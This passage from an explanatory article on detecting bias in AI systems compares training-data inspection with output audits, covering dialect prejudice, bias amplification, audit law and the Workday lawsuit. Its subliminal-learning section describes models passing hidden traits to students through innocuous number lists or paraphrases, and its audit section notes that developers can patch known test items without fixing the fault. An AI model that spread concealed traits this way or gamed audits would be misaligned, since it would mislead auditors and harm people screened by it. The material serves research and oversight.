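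To measure bias, the researchers used 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and counted how often a model rated the stereotyped one as more probable. A neutral model would do so 50% of the time. Adding the stereotypes raised the n-gram models' scores by at most a percentage point. The smaller transformers' average score rose from 43% to 52%, while the larger transformers' average went from 51% to 49%, a change well within the normal variation between models.

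The added sentences were the same each time, so nobody could have predicted all three results by reading or counting them. The scores stayed low when stereotypes made up half of a tiny training set of 2,000 sentences. They passed 50% only when the researchers added far more neutral text, which presumably taught the models enough language to pick up the stereotypes.

Kabir and colleagues still conclude that training data plays the dominant role, and some of their results support this. With no stereotypes added, one type of transformer scored 34% when trained on Wikipedia from 2018 and 47% on the 2020 version. But their larger transformers had at most 14 million parameters, compared with billions in commercial models, and the added text already affected them less than the smaller ones.

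### Which stage of training to inspect

After pre-training, developers train a language model on instruction data, which consists of requests with good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage matters more for bias. They trained each of two models, OLMo and T5, on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination, and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models.

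Most of these biases were errors of reasoning rather than prejudices about groups. One was the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Another was belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On one measure of belief bias, training on their own instruction data had moved the two models in opposite directions, OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50. After the swap, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction.

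Across all 32 biases, models that shared their pre-training resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But the groups overlapped heavily. On a measure of separation where 1 means completely distinct groups, grouping by pre-training scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01.

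This agrees with the finding, mentioned at the start, that social biases appear early in pre-training. It is weaker evidence that the biases come from the pre-training text. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, and the experiment swapped their instruction data but not their pre-training text, so either the text or the design could explain why each model kept its biases.

### When outputs are more skewed than the data

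A system can also exaggerate a pattern in its data, which researchers call bias amplification. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label what people in photographs were doing and whether they were men or women. Women made up 67% of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84% of those the model labelled as cooking in new ones. The skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 7.2 points for activities in which more than 70% of the people were of one sex.

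A model can amplify a bias even if it learns the proportions correctly. Suppose it can identify the cook's sex in half of the photographs. In the other half, it always guesses "woman", because two in three cooks are women. It will label 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the cooks as women. In such cases, the training data shows the direction of the bias but understates its size. Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by more than 40% by making the model keep its labels closer to the training proportions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

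Some apparent amplification comes from a poor comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from a written prompt. They requested pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with the pictures the program had learned from. Writing G and T for the percentage of women in the generated and training pictures:

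amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures (G) and 25% of those in the training pictures (T), which gives (50 − 10) − (50 − 25) = 15 points of amplification. But many training captions stated the person's sex, which the prompts never did. Women made up 40% of the engineers in training pictures with such captions and 10% of those in the other training pictures. The generated pictures show no amplification compared with the training pictures whose captions didn't state the person's sex.

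People tend to mention sex in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. The average amplification therefore fell as the researchers chose training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts:

| Training pictures used in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
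| Captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both of these conditions | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates the amplification because many of the captions specified which sex to draw. For captions that did not, amplification was 2.05 points.

These results are good evidence that data can predict behaviour if one looks at the right part of it. But finding the right part requires knowing how users will word their requests. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The averages also leave out occupations in which the training and generated pictures leaned in opposite directions, which is where the data would be most misleading.

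### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one language model to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on those lists. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than usual.

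Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can have the same effect. They told a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed any that mentioned dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points compared with a student whose teacher had no favourite. It still rose by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

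The effect also depends on how developers train the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they used LoRA, a widely used method that trains a small add-on and needs less computation, but not when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. The student's standing instructions mattered too. In one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the same instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time with none. The rate before training was 9%.

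Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found a much stronger effect with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its parameters adjusted did so 3% of the time. But other common ways of keeping a model close to its starting point also strengthened the effect, as did adding more varied examples, so it is less likely to be a quirk of LoRA alone.

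Reading the data would probably not reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the parameters of the teacher and student made the effect 1.3 to 1.9 times as large, which suggests that the signal has no meaning for a reader to find. In some of its experiments, however, the model's gradients on the data correlated with the teacher's bias, so attribution methods that use gradients might detect the trait.

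In these studies, teacher models mostly passed on a fondness for animals, and a prejudice about race or sex might not spread as easily. Feng and colleagues passed on a teacher's attitude to Catholicism through answers to everyday requests, which is closer to bias about a group, but they note that such data often contains faint traces that people can spot. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it also occurs in models that process pictures. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which would use an output audit to check the data.

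### Prejudice that remains after safety training

Developers also use later training to stop models from giving offensive answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether this removes racial prejudice or only hides it. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American Language and in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. Some of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "am" instead of "be".

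Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' answers with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were more negative than those in any of the surveys. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on people's ratings, associated the dialect most strongly with negative adjectives but gave only positive ones when asked directly about African Americans. The models also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and, in an imaginary murder case, chose the death penalty for them more often.

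Later studies found a similar split. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same pre-training data, one with safety training and one without. Safety training cut the rate at which the model agreed with negative statements about Black people from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on a word-association task using "black" and "white", biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The paper attributes this rise to the safer model reading the two words as colours rather than as references to race. When the task used racial names, the rate was 38.5%, so the 91.4% is a poor guide to how the model treats people whose race is clear. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two smaller Llama models through safety training and found that open bias fell while hidden bias stayed about the same.

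*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The models scored 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the tweets in African American Language more negatively, and the gap was larger when they scored both tweets together, as a recruiter comparing candidates might. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who got positive answers when they asked models openly about race, but a model may have learned to describe a group positively while still rating its dialect negatively.

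These findings expose a weakness in output audits that use names. Most of the recent models in the name-swap tests described earlier favoured Black candidates. An employer that tested only names could therefore conclude that its model slightly favours Black applicants, and miss that it marks down anyone whose cover letter contains features of the dialect.

Deas and colleagues found that genuine African American Language is rare in pre-training data and that many of the examples reinforce stereotypes, so inspecting this data might have raised the suspicion sooner. But nobody could have predicted from it alone how safety training would change the answers, since the two versions of Llama 3 had learned from the same text. The later training data needs checking too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the programs developers use to rate answers during this stage often give lower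 scores to text in the dialect.

### Facebook's job adverts

Facebook's system for delivering job adverts shows that a system can produce bias even when its users don't ask for it. The campaign group Global Witness investigated adverts that did not target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw adverts for mechanics, according to Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the way Facebook delivered job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

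Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that it simply uses algorithms to find the people most interested in an advert, just as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine and not a gardening one. If so, the system may be reproducing a real difference in interest. However, anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman on Facebook does not know which job adverts she was not shown.

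Reading the adverts or the advertisers' settings would not have revealed the bias. Records of who had clicked on past adverts might have revealed it, but they would be hard to interpret. A woman cannot click on an advert she never sees, so the records would understate women's interest if the system had already been showing such adverts mostly to men.

An experiment could test Meta's argument by showing the mechanics' advert to 10,000 women and 10,000 men chosen at random from Facebook's users. If 25 women and 400 men clicked, women would make up 6% of those interested, which would match the advert's actual delivery. If 100 women and 400 men clicked, women would make up 20%, and the system would be exaggerating the difference in interest between men and women. The first result would support Meta's account of how the system works, but not its view that interest should decide who hears about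 a job. The 25 interested women might still have a complaint if Facebook normally didn't show the advert to most of them.

### What each method would miss

Neither method would reliably catch all of these biases:

| Source of bias | Inspecting the data | Auditing the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped text | Finds the text, but not how strongly the model will react to it | Measures the reaction, if the test covers that stereotype |
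| Guessing the more common sex | Shows the direction but understates the size | Measures the size |
| A trait passed on by another model | Usually misses it, unless someone checks the model that wrote the data | Finds it only if the auditor tests for that trait under similar instructions |
| Prejudice against a dialect | May find missing or stereotyped examples | Misses it if the test only changes names |
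| Skewed delivery of adverts | Needs records of past clicks, which may themselves be skewed | Measures who saw the adverts |

Resolving the dispute over pre-training would take an experiment that changes only the training text. Researchers could train two models of the same design on collections that differ only in how they portray a group, then give both the same instruction data and safety training. They would publish a prediction of the models' bias, based on the text alone, before testing them with names, dialects and realistic tasks. Itzhak and colleagues decided against training models from scratch because of the cost. Smaller models are affordable, but Kabir and colleagues' results show why the experiment would need several sizes. If the predictions became less accurate as the models grew, inspecting the data could not replace auditing the largest models.

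Subliminal learning has yet to be tested on prejudice. A teacher model told to prefer white job applicants could write lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists could then assess matched CVs with different names. Repeating this with and without LoRA, and with a student built on a different model from the teacher's, would show whether the effect threatens real hiring tools or mainly matters in laboratory demonstrations.

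## What each method costs, and what access and law allow

The choice between auditing outputs and tracing data also depends on the investigator's access and budget. A journalist may only be able to query a hiring tool, while its developer can also read the training records.

| | Output audit | Data tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Queries to the system, or records of its decisions and of people's groups | The training data, and for most attribution methods the trained model too |
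| Cost | Low for name-swap tests, higher if someone has to follow up the people the system rejected | Low for searching and reading a sample, high for attribution or retraining with a large model |
| When it finds bias | Once a working system exists, often after it has affected people | Before training if inspection is enough, otherwise after |
| Does it identify a cause? | A name-swap test shows that the name matters, but not why | It suggests causes, which retraining can test |
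| What it misses | Groups, tasks and wordings that the auditor did not test | Bias from thresholds, prompts and the way staff use the system |

### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability a model gives to each possible answer. This can expose a bias that doesn't show in the answers. For example, a model might answer "yes" for two CVs that differ only in the name, but give that answer a probability of 95% for one and 60% for the other. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about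 how developers built the system and how people use it, including code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

An auditor who has a model's weights may not have its training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A name-swap test needs neither, and a search for stereotyped text needs only the data. Influence functions need both, so outsiders can rarely use them on a commercial model.

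Casper and colleagues argue that auditing a system only by querying it can mislead. An auditor cannot try every input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Nor can the auditor tell whether a model gives unbiased answers or a separate filter removes the biased ones. Developers who know the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Test data can also share the faults of the training data and so fail to reveal them.

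These are good reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of fairness, but weaker reasons to doubt a gap that an audit has found. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and the queries are easy to repeat.

Developers have reasons to refuse broader access. It could help competitors copy a system or attackers exploit its weaknesses, and training records may contain personal information. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google also claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for measuring a gap between groups, but not for finding the cause.

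Auditors can sometimes inspect a model while keeping it confidential. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them analyse it through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or in a secure research facility, with legal protections for confidential information. Amsterdam did something similar with its welfare model, running journalists' tests on the city's own data.

### Measuring a gap without knowing people's groups

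An auditor comparing a tool's decisions about Black and white applicants has to know each applicant's race, but many companies do not record it. Asking applicants works only if enough of them answer, and most applicants in the pymetrics study did not state their race. Name-swap tests avoid this problem because the auditor invents the applicants.

Auditors who have names and addresses can estimate each person's race. A common American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used to check car lenders for discrimination. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the same surname and adjusts for where the person lives. With only two groups, the calculation is:

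odds of being Black = [P(Black | surname) ÷ P(white | surname)] × [P(area | Black) ÷ P(area | white)]

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant is Black are then (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 3 = 2, or a two-thirds chance. The calculation assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

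The method makes many mistakes about individuals. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the estimate often depends mainly on the address, and it may classify a Black person in a mostly white area as white. The estimate can also be wrong for people who take a spouse's surname.

Such mistakes can exaggerate a gap. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for a job, and 600 of the Black applicants and 100 of the white ones live in mostly Black areas. A tool recommends 40% of applicants from those areas and 60% of applicants from mostly white areas, whatever their race. If the surnames are uninformative, an auditor who assigns everyone to the likelier group gets the second row:

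| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 480 of 1,000 = 48% | 580 of 1,000 = 58% | 0.83 |
| Estimated groups | 280 of 700 = 40% | 780 of 1,300 = 60% | 0.67 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule with the true groups and fails it with the estimated ones. Other mistakes make a gap look smaller than it is. If the auditor had mislabelled a random 20% of each group, the measured rates would have been 50% and 56%, a gap of six points instead of the true ten. Asking a sample of applicants their race would help the auditor learn which kind of mistake is more common.

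### Rules in the European Union

EU data protection law restricts the use of information it classes as sensitive, which includes ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Estimating ethnicity from a surname may not avoid the restriction, because the EU's highest court has ruled that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can itself count as sensitive.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives developers a reason to use this information. Davis and Schmidt (2025) explain in *Standardised bias?* that Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for possible sources of bias, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce certain biases. The Act therefore allowed these developers to process sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit,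 education and welfare.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. It gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting public services. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must control who sees the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

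The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be "necessary", but legislators restored "strictly necessary", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). National Law Review reported in January that the EU's data protection authorities wanted the stricter test.

The safeguards protect people's privacy but may make audits harder. Organisations must not let other parties access the sensitive data, a rule that, read literally, could prevent an independent auditor from checking the results. An organisation that deletes the data after correcting a bias may also have to collect them again to test the next version.

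The permission does not require the organisations that the amendment newly covers to look for bias. The amendment also delays the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 10, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses such as hiring and credit, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, a developer of a hiring tool may use ethnicity data to check for bias, but Article 10 does not require it to.

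Developers who follow an approved European standard can presume they comply with the Act. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, developers must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of fairness for each risk, and decide before testing how much error they will tolerate. The draft requires them to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

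A system can pass tests of its outputs and still lead to unequal outcomes. For example, a hiring tool might recommend equal shares of men and women, but recruiters might then interview mostly the men. The mandatory tests could miss this because the bias enters after the tool makes its recommendations.

Davis and Schmidt warned that a standard might be too vague to guide developers or too rigid for the many uses of AI. The draft leaves developers a lot of freedom. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its entry at the German standards institute DIN, says its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Some freedom is sensible, because no single definition of fairness suits every decision. But Napolitano points out that only the developer and the authorities see these choices, and that most high-risk systems need no outside audit before use.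 A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which definition the developer chose or how large a gap it would accept.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, applies only to automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

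The auditor calculates impact ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no minimum that a tool must reach. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 180 of them are men, the interview rates are 18% for men and 2% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.11.

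The city's rules also allow audits that pool records from several employers. Employers can rely on such an audit if they have contributed their own records or have never used the tool. In the pymetrics study, pooling hid gaps at individual positions, so a valid audit may provide little information about the job an applicant wants.

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because the employer may not use a tool that the law covers. But the city's enforcement agency appears to have overlooked violations. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

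The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a summary reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025). Applicants who do not know about a tool are unlikely to complain about it.

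Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose records that published audits leave out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring software without success, and that some rejections came within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that the plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this, saying in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools look only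 at qualifications and that its customers control hiring.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reports that Workday cited decisions by two appeals courts to argue that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

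In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the records obtained for the case do not include it.

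If this is correct, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their evidence, since nobody can compare older and younger applicants without knowing their ages. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have filled that gap, because the law covers only race and sex.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This similarity is weak evidence because most applications fail at both groups of employers. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced before and after each employer switched a feature on.

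Workday's argument against treating all the applicants as one group is stronger. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them separately. The cause of any bias could therefore vary between employers. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

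### Investigating one hiring tool

An employer with access to both its decisions and its training data can combine the two methods. For example, a hypothetical retailer might screen applicants for a manager's job with a tool trained on recruiters' past decisions.

The retailer mainly wants to avoid turning away people who could do the job, so it requires the false negative rates for men and women to be within ten percentage points of each other. It then interviews everyone the tool recommends, plus 100 men and 100 women chosen at random from those the tool rejects. The interviewers do not know which applicants the tool recommended.

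| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 400 |
| Recommended | 200 | 140 |
| Recommended and suitable | 160 | 112 |
| Rejected but suitable (estimated from the sample) | 20% of 200 = 40 | 40% of 260 = 104 |
| False negative rate | 40 of 200 = 20% | 104 of 216 = 48% |

The tool misses suitable women more than twice as often as suitable men. Interviewers can be prejudiced too, so the retailer should later compare their judgments with the job performance of the people it hires. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, says in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that most organisations keep screening and performance data in separate systems.

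The retailer starts with cheap tests of the outputs to find the cause. Changing only the first name on 1,000 CVs makes almost no difference. Adding a two-year career break lowers the share the tool recommends by 20 percentage points, and such breaks are more common among the women who applied than among the men.

The retailer then uses attribution to rank the training examples by their effect on this penalty. Many of the top-ranked examples are rejections by one regional office. Retraining without 240 of that office's rejections cuts the penalty to 6 points, while retraining without 240 randomly chosen rejections leaves it at 19. The office's files show that it often rejected people with career breaks who had as much experience as those it accepted.

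Deleting the 240 applications would leave the tool with fewer examples of people who have had career breaks. The retailer instead asks other recruiters to reassess the applications with the employment dates hidden, and retrains the tool on the new decisions.

The retailer then repeats the interviews with 400 new applicants of each sex. The estimated false negative rates are now 23% for men and 30% for women. The 7-point gap is within the tolerance, but the margin of error is roughly 10 points with samples this small, so the retailer keeps interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. It also checks other groups and looks for a gap in the opposite direction, which Amsterdam found after repairing its welfare model.

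A retailer that bought the tool from a vendor could measure the gap but might not be able to see the training data. Bana recommends that employers' contracts require selection rates for each position and demographic group. To trace the cause, the retailer would need a contract that lets it or a trusted auditor examine the training records.
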